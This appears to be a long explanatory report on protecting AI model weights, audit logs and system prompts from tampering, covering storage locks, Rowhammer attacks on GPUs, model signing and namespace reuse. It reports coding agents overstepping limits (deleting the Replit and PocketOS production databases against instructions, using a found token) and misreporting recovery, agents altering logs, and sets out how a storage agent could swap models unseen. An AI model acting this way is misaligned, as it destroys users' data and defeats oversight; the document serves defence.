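AWS promises that compliance mode binds "any user, including the root user in your AWS account". AWS itself isn't a user of the account, so the lock is only a policy for its own engineers, and the customer has no technical means of checking what they do.

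Providers can also delete customers' data by mistake. In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, a large Australian pension fund, because of a configuration error. Backups with another provider helped UniSuper recover. The case didn't involve a retention lock, but it shows why a copy with a second company can be worth the extra cost.

The provider matters more if it is also the AI developer under audit. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop models and could store their models' audit records in their own clouds. A compliance lock would stop the team that runs the model from deleting a record, but not necessarily the company. An outside auditor would need a copy of the records, or at least a witness that holds the log's latest hash.

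### A new version under the same name

For weights, the most practical attack on a locked file probably leaves the file and its lock alone. Suppose a company stores an approved model as `support-model` in an S3 bucket. The 14 GB file is version A, in compliance mode until 2033. An AI agent that manages the company's storage may upload and delete files but has no special rights over locks. A server fetches `support-model` by name whenever it starts. The agent could then make these requests, one after another:

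| Request | S3's response | File the server gets by name |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete version A | Rejected | Version A |
| Upload a different model as `support-model` | Accepted, as version B | Version B |
| Delete `support-model` without giving a version | Accepted, with a "delete marker" on top | None |
| Remove the delete marker | Accepted | Version B |

The lock keeps version A's bytes unchanged throughout, so its hash still matches, and an auditor who checks its retention date will find nothing wrong. But the server no longer loads version A from the second request onwards. AWS explains that retention periods and legal holds don't prevent anyone from adding new versions or delete markers, and that delete markers have no protection.

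If the bucket has no default retention period, version B is stored without a lock, and the agent can permanently delete it later. Version A then becomes the current version again. The company could have served a different model for a week, and the bucket would look exactly as it did before. Only a log of the requests, or of the hashes the server loaded, would reveal the swap.

If the bucket locks every new file by default, version B remains as evidence. The company can't delete B before its lock expires either, even if it is a poisoned model, so it has to make sure no server loads B by mistake. It can upload the approved file again as version C or configure its servers to load version A.

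Requesting a specific version is a good defence. If the server's configuration contains the ID of version A, a new upload under the same name doesn't affect the server. Anyone substituting the model would then have to change the configuration, which is a much smaller file for the company to protect. A server that checks the weights' hash when it loads them would also detect the swap, provided the expected hash came from somewhere the agent couldn't write to.

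On Azure, the outcome depends on which policy the customer chose. Under a container-level policy, the second request would fail, because Azure rejects any upload that would overwrite an existing file. After the retention period expires, the customer can delete the file but still can't overwrite it. Under a version-level policy, according to Microsoft, the upload succeeds and becomes the current version, as at Amazon.

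Google rejects the upload if the bucket doesn't use versioning. If it does, the new file takes the old one's place. For a file that should never change, an error message is safer than a new version, although versioning is often useful because it lets people recover from accidental changes. A company that gives every model release its own name loses little by forbidding overwrites.

### File flags on Linux and BSD

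Linux's immutable and append-only flags offer some of the same protection on a single machine, but root can clear either with one command. An agent that runs under an ordinary user account can't clear them, so an append-only log would keep the lines the agent had already written, though the agent could add false ones.

Linux treats the right to change these flags as a separate privilege, which an operator can withhold even from a program running as root. Docker, a widely used program for running software in isolated containers, withholds it by default, so an agent with root rights inside such a container normally can't clear a flag. It can if somebody starts the container in "privileged" mode, which people sometimes do to get rid of a permission error.

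The flags also don't always prevent substitution. The immutable flag protects a file from being renamed, but it doesn't protect the folder that contains it. Someone with write access one level up can rename the folder from `models` to `models-old`, create a new `models` folder, and put another weight file in it under the original name. The server then loads the new file, even though the protected one is intact. An administrator can prevent this by also setting the flag on the folders above.

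The append-only flag also prevents renaming, but most servers rename a log when it gets too big and start a new one. Administrators usually solve this with a script that clears the flag, renames the log and sets the flag again. The script needs permission to clear the flag, so anyone who can edit the script can also clear the flag.

BSD, a family of operating systems related to Unix, has a stricter variant. On FreeBSD, its best-known member, an administrator can set a "system" immutable or append-only flag on a file and then raise the security level of the kernel, the core of the operating system. At level 1 or above, not even root can clear those flags. The kernel also blocks direct writes to disks in use, which would otherwise let root change a file's bytes without going through the file system. Root can raise the level, but only a restart can lower it, much as a locked chip register stays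 locked until the next reset.

The restart is again the weak point. FreeBSD leaves the security level off unless the administrator configures it, and reads the setting from an ordinary file at start-up. If this file doesn't have an immutable flag, an intruder can edit it, restart the machine and clear every flag, although somebody may notice the interruption to the service. If the flags and start-up files are set correctly, an intruder would need access to the machine's console, or to the disk itself, to get around the lock.

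### Agent logs protected by convention

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found that many AI agents don't use even these flags, so a malicious tool can overwrite their logs. The paper's case study covers OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, and three similar agents. In all four, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages. An attacker who takes over the message-processing code may also be able to bypass the file controls.

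A log can also look append-only because the program that writes it only adds entries. *memorywire* (2026), a design for storing what agents remember, keeps an audit log of who approved, merged or deleted each memory. The code has a command to add entries to the log but none to change or delete them. However, the log is a SQLite database stored in a single file, so anyone who can write to that file can use another program to remove an approval or forge one to incriminate a colleague.

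The paper acknowledges this weakness and lists three remedies planned for the next version. Hash-chained entries would reveal many edits, a regular export to a bucket with Object Lock would preserve a copy, and the user interface would get read-only access to the database. The export is probably the most important, because an intruder with write access to the file could recompute the hash chain. A simpler step, not in the plan, would be to run the agent and the logging program under different user accounts, so that the operating system stops the agent from opening the log for writing.

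AI agents can pose this risk as well as outside attackers. Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found in a 2026 preprint that agents altered logs they could write to. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did, however, have the agents' transcripts, including spoofed tool calls.

### Rules that exist only in words

OpenClaw and similar agents keep safety rules in text files that the software adds to the model's input. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* points out that only the model applies these rules and that later text can override them.

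#### Grok's system prompt, May 2025

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that in the early hours of May 14 someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the text that the operator places before every conversation. The person had bypassed the code review that xAI required for such changes.

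The control was therefore a review procedure, and at least one person, apparently an employee, could change the live prompt without completing the review. xAI could easily restore the prompt because it was short and the company had the earlier version, but it couldn't undo the replies people had already read.

The incident required no change to Grok's weights, so a hash check on the weight file would have passed throughout, even though the chatbot's behaviour had changed for millions of users. An operator that freezes a model's weights to keep its behaviour stable should protect the system prompt in the same way.

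xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, as well as a team to monitor replies around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Publication lets outsiders notice changes, but only if the published text is the one in use, which they can't verify.

#### Replit's code freeze, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

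The freeze existed only in the conversation. The agent had working credentials for the live database, so the database carried out its commands. The agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. After a data loss, people should check the storage system before believing an agent's account of what can be recovered.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production databases. Replit also worked on a mode in which users can plan with the agent but the agent can't change anything. The separation matters more, because an agent without credentials for the live database can't delete it, no matter what instructions it receives or how it interprets them.

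#### PocketOS's database, April 2026

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was running in Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a problem with its credentials while working on a test environment. It then found an access token in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume contained the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

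The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and hadn't realised it could also be used to delete volumes. Any person or program that could read that file could therefore destroy the company's data with one request, which Railway's interface carried out without asking for confirmation.

Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the database, so both disappeared together. The newest copy PocketOS had elsewhere was about three months old. Railway later restored the data, which PocketOS could not have done itself, but customers shouldn't count on such a recovery.

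A retention lock can protect a database's backups but not the live database, which has to change with every booking. If PocketOS had copied its database every night to a bucket in a separate account, in compliance mode for 30 days, the agent could have destroyed at most one day of bookings. The nightly job would need permission to upload new files but not to delete any, and the keys for the backup account should not be in any file the agent can read.

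## Attacks on weights in memory since 2019

A model's weights don't change while the model is in service, so an operator could in principle lock them completely. But locking the stored file leaves the working copy in GPU memory writable, and an altered copy can stay in use until the next restart, which may be weeks away.

Jain and colleagues point out that even confidential computing, a hardware mode that isolates a customer's work from the cloud provider, leaves the weights unencrypted in GPU memory and only restricts access to them. Access controls stop programs from writing to the weights directly, but since 2025 researchers have shown that a program on the same GPU can change neighbouring data without writing to it.

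### What one flipped bit does

Many models store each weight in 16 bits, in a format that resembles scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent E from 0 to 31, and ten hold a fraction F from 0 to 1,023. For most values of E, the weight is

w = ±2^(E−15) × (1 + F/1024)

The weight 0.5 has F = 0 and E = 14, or 01110 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on which of the 16 bits it hits.

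| Bit flipped in the weight 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50049 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to E, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. This bit is almost always 0 because nearly all weights in a trained model are smaller than 1. The part of the model that uses the enlarged weight produces a huge number, which can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Many large language models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, and the same flip there turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

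Weights rounded to 8-bit integers are less fragile. Each is an integer from −128 to 127 multiplied by a scale factor that many weights share, so flipping one bit of the integer changes it by at most 128.

### Thirteen flips in 2019

In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan showed that an attacker could still ruin a model with 8-bit weights. They targeted ResNet-18, an image classifier whose weights take up 93 million bits. Flipping 13 selected bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

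The difference came from choosing the bits well. The researchers used gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. Training uses gradients to reduce that error, but they can also identify the bits that would increase it most if flipped. This requires a copy of the weights, so keeping them secret gives a company some protection, but anyone can download an open-weight model and work out in advance which bits to flip.

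The paper assumed that an attacker could flip chosen bits in memory. Researchers did not know for another six years whether anyone could do this on a GPU.

### Rowhammer

DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every cell many times a second. The cells lie in rows, and repeatedly reading one row disturbs the rows next to it. If a neighbouring cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. Researchers first described this effect, called Rowhammer, on ordinary computers more than a decade ago. The attacker's program only has to read its own memory, so access controls have no forbidden write to block.

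Newer memory has tended to be more vulnerable. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type common in phones. Manufacturers have added circuits that look for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but attackers have repeatedly found access patterns that these circuits miss.

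An attacker has little control over which cells flip, since the weak cells differ from one chip to the next. To alter a model, the attacker has to find weak cells and then get the system to place the victim's weights in them.

### GPUHammer

GPUs were harder to attack than ordinary processors because their memory takes about four times as long to respond and refreshes its cells more often, which leaves less time to disturb a row. Lin and colleagues made up for this by running many accesses in parallel. With error correction off, they flipped eight bits across four banks (sections of a memory chip) on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out.

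They then used such flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a single weight cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. The best of these classifiers normally get about 80% of test images right, so the largest drop left almost no correct answers.

A 16-bit weight always starts at an even byte, so a given weak cell always holds the same bit of whatever weight is stored there. About one weak cell in 16 holds the highest exponent bit. If the positions are random, the chance that at least one of the attacker's eight flips hits that bit is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40%.

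The attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU as the model, which is possible when a cloud company lets several customers take turns on one. An operator that has a GPU to itself is exposed only to its own programs, but these could include code written by an AI agent with permission to use the GPU.

### Attacks on the GPU's page tables

Three later attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, targeted the GPU's page tables, which are more valuable to an attacker than the weights. Page tables record which part of memory each program's addresses refer to. The GPU stores them in the same memory as everything else, so a bit flip in the right entry can make a program's address point to memory that the program has no right to use.

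From there, an attacker could overwrite a model's weights with any values, instead of hoping for a useful bit flip. All three attacks also gave the attacker administrator rights on the host computer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDDRHammer and GeForge did this with the computer's IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is a circuit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. GPUBreach gained administrator rights even with the IOMMU on.

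GDDRHammer also produced many more bit flips by disturbing a row from both sides. An attacker who has administrator rights no longer needs Rowhammer, because they can make the serving program load a different file, even if the original is on a write-locked drive.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores check bits with the data. Workstation GPUs like the A6000 appear to use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. That takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB of the A6000's 48 GB, and ECC can slow the GPU down. Some cloud companies let customers switch ECC off.

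The usual error-correcting code can correct one flipped bit and detect two, because any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four bits.

- After one flip, the stored bits are one step from the original and at least three from any other valid combination. The circuit restores the original.
- After two flips, they may be two steps from the original and two from another valid combination. The circuit can tell that something is wrong but not which combination to restore.
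- After three flips, they may be only one step from a wrong combination. The circuit then "corrects" a fourth bit and returns false data without an alarm.

ECC works well against accidental bit flips. A stray particle or an ageing cell typically flips a single bit, and a second such fault is unlikely to hit the same 16 bytes before the memory corrects the first. Without ECC, an accidental flip in a weight stays until the operator reloads the model. It will usually be harmless, as the 100 random flips of 2019 suggest, but an accidental flip in the highest exponent bit is as damaging as a deliberate one.

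ECC also stopped the first four GPU attacks, which produced so few flips that two rarely fell close together.

### GPUThor

GPUThor, published in September 2026, produced enough bit flips to change that. In earlier attacks, many of the memory accesses were meant to divert the memory's own defences. Lin and colleagues studied how NVIDIA's GPUs merge repeated accesses and when the defences act, which let them direct more of the accesses at the rows next to the target. They tested four banks on each of four GPU models with ECC off.

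| Attack | GPU | Flips per GB, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The best-known attack of this type on ordinary DDR4 memory reached 550,000 flips per GB, so GPUs no longer look much safer than other computers. An attacker also depends less on luck, because even at GPUThor's lowest rate, roughly 4,500 weak cells in every gigabyte would hold the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. Some of these cells can only flip from 1 to 0, which would not enlarge a weight, but an attacker needs only one that flips from 0 to 1.

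The tests produced about 189,000 bit flips in total. In 387 cases two flips fell within the same 16 bytes, and in two cases three did. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both of the triple flips. The four banks tested on that card hold about a quarter of a gigabyte of its 24 GB. At the same rate, the whole card would have almost 200 places where three bits can flip together, although an estimate based on two cases is very rough.

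The A6000 was the only GPU on which Lin and colleagues could repeat the test with ECC enabled, because they had rented the other three from a cloud company that didn't offer the setting. They caused an average of one uncorrectable double flip per hour on the A6000, and estimate one every 20 minutes for the A5000.

An uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset. On a cloud system, recovery can take up to 20 minutes. The GPU also permanently replaces the affected row with a spare. After nine such errors in one bank, or 512 in the whole memory, the GPU is flagged as defective and qualifies for replacement. An attacker who caused one error an hour would reach 512 in about three weeks, and could reach nine in one bank much sooner.

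However, the GPU doesn't stop immediately after it detects a double flip, and programs can still use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds. The researchers could use a corrupted page table to gain administrator rights on a computer with ECC on, either during that time or with triple flips.

For the weights themselves, 10 milliseconds matter much less. An A6000 reads its memory at up to 768 GB per second, so it needs at least 18 milliseconds to read 14 GB of weights once, which a language model must do for every word or part of a word it produces. A double flip in the weights would therefore cause an outage before the model finished one wrong word, but a triple flip could cause wrong answers for weeks. So ECC still protects weights quite well against direct flips, but it no longer reliably keeps an attacker from gaining the access needed to overwrite them.

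### Data-centre memory and NVIDIA's response

All the flips in the table above occurred in GDDR6, the memory used in workstation and gaming GPUs. The largest AI models run on data-centre GPUs such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips close to the processor. Nobody appears to have published a successful Rowhammer attack on HBM in these GPUs.

That is weak evidence that HBM is safe, since GDDR6 also had no known bit flips until somebody found a way to look for them. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which an older type, HBM2, flipped bits after about 20,000 accesses, and Lin and colleagues note that HBM's individual memory chips are built much like other memory chips. In 2025 they knew of no study of the newer HBM2e and HBM3, because researchers had no open test equipment for them.

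NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer on GPUs has been to turn on ECC. The GPUThor researchers consider ECC insufficient and call for stronger defences. They reported their results to NVIDIA on April 29, 2026, and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA asked them to keep the findings confidential until August 25, when it planned to publish a security notice.

An operator with GDDR6 cards should still turn ECC on, since it corrects almost all flips and detects most of the others. The GPU also counts corrected errors, and a sudden rise could be an early sign of an attack. Not sharing the GPU with strangers probably helps more. A lasting fix has to come from the memory makers. Their standards body, JEDEC, has specified memory that counts accesses to each row, but as of 2025 the GPUHammer researchers knew of no commercial system that used it.

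### Edits that change what a model does

A change that leaves a model working but alters its behaviour in the attacker's favour is more dangerous to an operator than one that reduces the model to random guessing, which is easy to notice. Researchers had already used bit flips to put backdoors into image classifiers, and a claim from November 2026 suggests how small such a change might be in a language model.

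*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post by Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports an experiment in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. The researchers gave Astra a limited number of test runs on practice problems. Astra changed 131,072 of the roughly 0.8 billion weights, or 0.016%. The small model's reported score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

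The edit helped the model finish more of its solutions but didn't teach it any mathematics. Before the edit, the model hit its length limit in 93% of attempts, typically because it was repeating itself. Astra traced the repetition to one pattern of values that two of the model's layers produced, and subtracted that pattern from 64 columns of weights in each. Afterwards, the model hit the limit in 33.1% of attempts. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute accept this explanation and cite a critic who found that the gain shrinks sharply when the model picks its words under different settings. They repeated other parts of the MIT study, but not this edit.

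Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Astra. The score rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how many test runs Claude could use. Claude changed different weights than Astra had, close to the model's output. One change made the model choose less likely words more often, and others altered how readily it wrote "Wait" or ended its reasoning. The first change alone brought the score to about 21%. An operator can get much the same effect from an ordinary setting in the serving software, so that setting needs protection too. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely repeats itself, no edit helped.

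The claim has held up in one replication, although the original is a blog post of early results and the replication is a single-author preprint. The result shows that a tiny edit can remove a fault that masks abilities the model already has, but not that it can add new ones.

An attacker may only need to remove a behaviour from a model. Kundu compares Astra's edit to a method that Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, which removes a behaviour by deleting one direction from a model's internal values. They used it to remove the refusal of harmful requests. The method changes many more weights than Astra did, but each only slightly. The model otherwise keeps working, so an operator who tested it on mathematics would probably not notice the change.

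Ahmed (2026) argues in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that a successful edit may come from trial and error rather than an understanding of the weights. This distinction matters for the science but hardly for security, because the altered model behaves the same either way. Kundu spent only $83.38 on model access for all ten experiments in the study.

Rowhammer alone couldn't make Astra's edit, which needed 131,072 exact changes. Someone who can write to GPU memory could make the edit almost instantly, because the changed weights take up only 256 KB.

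#### Finding a small edit by reading the weights

If AI models can edit weights, they might also be able to inspect them for tampering. Goworek and colleagues tested this by giving Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had poisoned so that a keyword made it write gibberish. Astra never found the keyword, but it identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the two had been trained separately. When the poisoned model was a copy of the clean one with a little extra training, Astra was right in seven of ten runs, which could be luck.

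In another test, Astra had to identify which of two add-ons for a model contained a backdoor. It did no better than chance, with 13 of 32 correct answers at one setting and 17 of 32 at another.

Ahmed scrambled the weights of an image classifier, which cut its accuracy from 82% to below 8%, and then gave them to Claude Opus 5.5. Claude reported that a pattern it expected was missing, but didn't notice the scrambling. It still guessed which set of images the classifier had been trained on.

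An operator with a trusted hash of the original weights could have detected all of these changes by comparing hashes, without understanding the model.

### Hashing the weights while the model runs

An operator can extend this protection to the copy in GPU memory by hashing it repeatedly. A recent processor core computes SHA-256 at very roughly 2 GB per second, so 14 GB takes about 7 seconds. Copying the weights from the GPU to the processor takes around half a second and can overlap with the hashing.

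If a check starts every T seconds and takes c seconds, an altered weight can go unreported for up to T + c seconds, and for half that on average. The longest exposure occurs when someone alters the first weight just after a check has read it, because the next check starts almost T seconds later and reports the change only when it finishes.

| Time between checks | Share of one processor core | Longest exposure |
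|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 70% | 17 seconds |
| 1 minute | 12% | 67 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 1.2% | about 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | about 1 hour |

A service that gives 50 answers per second could send out about 3,350 wrong ones in 67 seconds. An error of that length is much better than one that lasts until the next restart, and one processor core costs little compared with a GPU.

The GPU could also hash the weights itself, building a hash tree by processing thousands of blocks at once. An A6000 can read 14 GB in about 18 milliseconds. Even if hashing took ten times as long as reading, one check a minute would use 0.3% of the GPU's time. The tree would also show which block had changed, so the operator could reload just that block.

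The serving program may arrange the weights in memory differently from the file, or convert them to another format. The hash of the memory then won't match the hash of the file, so the operator needs a separate reference value. The program can compute one right after loading, once it has checked the file's signature. Any change to the weights between that check and the first hash of the memory would become part of the reference.

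When a check fails, the operator should save the altered weights for investigation before reloading, because a restart destroys the evidence. Logging each successful check also helps the operator tell which answers came from verified weights and which fell in the interval before the failure.

Repeated hashing works best against accidents and against Rowhammer attackers who can only flip bits, since such attackers can't easily undo a flip before the next check. If checks start on the minute, an attacker with write access can evade them by altering the weights at five seconds past, serving a few hundred chosen answers, and restoring the original weights at fifty seconds past. Random timing makes this riskier for the attacker. If a brief check falls at a random moment in each minute, a ten-second change has a one in six chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of ten such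 changes is 84%.

It is simpler for an administrator to replace the checking program with one that always reports success, or to give the original program a clean copy of the weights to read while the model uses another. The check must therefore run somewhere the administrator can't alter, and its result must be signed with a key the administrator doesn't hold.

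## Signed and attested weights since 2023

An operator who hashes the weights in GPU memory needs a trusted hash to compare the result with. For a downloaded model, that hash has to come from the publisher. Many publishers supply a model card, which describes the model's training data, intended use and test results. But Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in service is the one it describes.

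Google (2023) proposed that AI developers sign their models, as software publishers already sign programs. Tools for signing models are now in use, and some GPUs can sign a statement about their own firmware. Neither kind of signature covers every step from the publisher's file to the weights that produce an answer.

### Signing a list of hashes

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signed models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works. A model is usually a folder that contains the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The publisher's signing program

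1. hashes every file in the folder;
2. writes the file names and hashes into a list, called the manifest;
3. signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.

The user's program first checks the signature and the signer's identity. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the signed list.

One signature covers the whole folder because, with separate signatures, an attacker could combine the weights of version 2 with the tokenizer of version 1, and both files would pass verification. Under OMS, the old tokenizer's hash doesn't match the list for version 2. A program should also reject any file in the folder that isn't on the list, since an added script might run when the model loads.

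A processor core that hashes 2 GB per second needs more than eight minutes to hash a terabyte of weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, therefore suggests hashing portions of very large files separately. With 32 cores working in parallel, the terabyte takes about 16 seconds, if the disks can deliver the data that fast. The coalition also wants developers to sign models as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication.

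According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate for checking the signature from its servers. An intruder who controlled those servers could replace all three, so a careful user would keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier download.

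### Stolen keys and old versions

A signature shows that somebody used the signing key, but not that the publisher approved the model. An intruder who steals the key can sign a poisoned model, and it will pass every user's signature check. A publisher can keep the key in a hardware device that never releases it, but an intruder who takes over the attached computer may still be able to use the device to sign a model.

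Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to keep a long-lived signing key. A developer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or the training system identifies itself automatically. Sigstore then issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model, and records the signature and certificate in a public, append-only log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this log as a defence against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name.

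To forge a signature, an attacker then has to take over an account or the training system, and signing leaves a public record. The record helps only if someone checks it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing tool, advises publishers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. A publisher who does this will still learn of a forgery only after the attacker has signed the model, when some users may already be running it.

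An attacker can also supply an old model with its genuine signature, which is called a rollback attack. Suppose a certain phrase makes version 6 of a model reveal customers' data, and version 7 fixes the flaw. The signature on version 6 remains valid, so anyone who controls the download can still supply version 6.

NVIDIA signs each version of a model separately. The verification command it recommends takes the folder, the signature and the certificate, but not the version the user expects. It would therefore accept an older version, and apparently even a different NVIDIA model, if the files came with their own signature.

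To prevent a rollback, the signed list needs a version number, and the user's system must reject any version below a minimum kept in protected storage, such as a drive's RPMB area. The Update Framework, a 2010 design for software updates, uses signed version numbers and expiry dates in this way. OMS reserves space for such details, and in 2025 OpenSSF was working with the Coalition for Secure AI on adding the model version. If version 7 turns out to be worse than version 6, a strict minimum can block a return to version 6, but the publisher can sign the version 6 files again as version 8.

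The Coalition for Secure AI limits the guarantee to the time between signing and verification. It recommends checking a model after download and again just before loading it into memory. These checks can't detect bit flips or other changes after loading.

### The quantized files that people run

Many people who run a model on their own computer download a quantized version, with weights rounded to about 4 bits each, instead of the files the developer signed. These versions are often in the GGUF format. The person who makes one is usually not the model's developer and can sign the new file, but the signature shows only who made it. That person could add a backdoor during the conversion, and the signature would still be valid.

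A user could detect this by repeating the conversion from the signed weights and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found a usable file in 198. None of these recorded everything the paper's test required for an exact repetition. The source weights and any calibration data were available for 148, but no file or model card recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings.

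These settings matter because the conversion searches for the best scale factor for each group of weights. A compiler may combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds the result once instead of twice. The tiny difference can change the chosen scale and therefore the stored bytes.

Liu and Tsai tried to repeat the conversion for four repositories that disclosed their inputs. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they added the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact rounding recipe for each part of the model, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors and five of eight on Arm.

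One compiler setting made the converted model files identical on every platform tested and raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.06%. But the setting isn't the default in llama.cpp, the program most people use for these conversions.

If a conversion can't be repeated exactly, a checker has to tolerate small differences between honest conversions. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could hide small, evenly scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights among these differences, or 14 million weights in a model with 7 billion. A targeted edit also escaped their statistical test. Exact repetition would expose both kinds of tampering, but not a backdoor already in the source weights, which it would reproduce.

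### Model names that change owners

Many programs choose a model by its name alone. On Hugging Face, the name consists of an author and a model, as in `DentalAI/toothfAIry`, a fictional example from *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025). The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an author deleted an account, anybody could register the account's name again. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old name, and programs that still used that name would download it.

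If the author deletes the account, downloads fail until somebody takes over the name, so users have a chance to notice. Users get less warning when a model is transferred. If another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so programs keep working and their owners have no reason to change them. If the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, the redirection stops and the same programs receive the stranger's model.

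Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial services. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered Hugging Face models whose author accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When they deployed the models, the code ran and gave them access to the environment that hosted each model. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited rights. They removed the code after the demonstration.

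Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register. Since they reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned for abandoned models every day and blocked their deployment. The researchers still considered the wider risk unresolved when they published their findings in September 2025.

The original file can stay intact while users receive a different one, as when a new version is stored under an old name in cloud storage. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning the model to a specific commit, a saved state of the repository. A commit's ID is a hash that depends on the files, so a new owner can't practically give different files the same ID. If the original commit has disappeared, the download fails, which is inconvenient but much safer than loading a stranger's model.

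A user who requests a model by commit ID still relies on the hub to send the right files. The user can remove that dependence by storing the expected SHA-256 hashes and checking the downloaded files against them.

| What the program checks | Stranger's model under a reused name | Older version from the same publisher | File altered by the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
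| Publisher's signature | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Commit ID in the request | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Stored hash, computed again by the user | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

A signature check blocks a stranger's model only if the program requires a particular signer. A program that checks only for a valid signature would accept a model the stranger had signed.

Loading by hash is the strictest choice, but somebody has to update the hash for every new version. The publisher's signature helps with that step because the operator can check it once, test the model, approve its hash, and have every server load only files with that hash.

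### Measured loading

An outside auditor can't tell from this arrangement whether a server really loaded the approved file, because the server's administrator could falsify the report. Measured loading gives the auditor evidence from a chip instead. Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with a set of special registers. Software can't write a chosen value to these registers. It can only extend them, which means that the chip computes

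new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where the measurement is normally the hash of a program or file. The register starts at a fixed value, usually zeros, and for the registers used during start-up only a restart of the machine sets it back.

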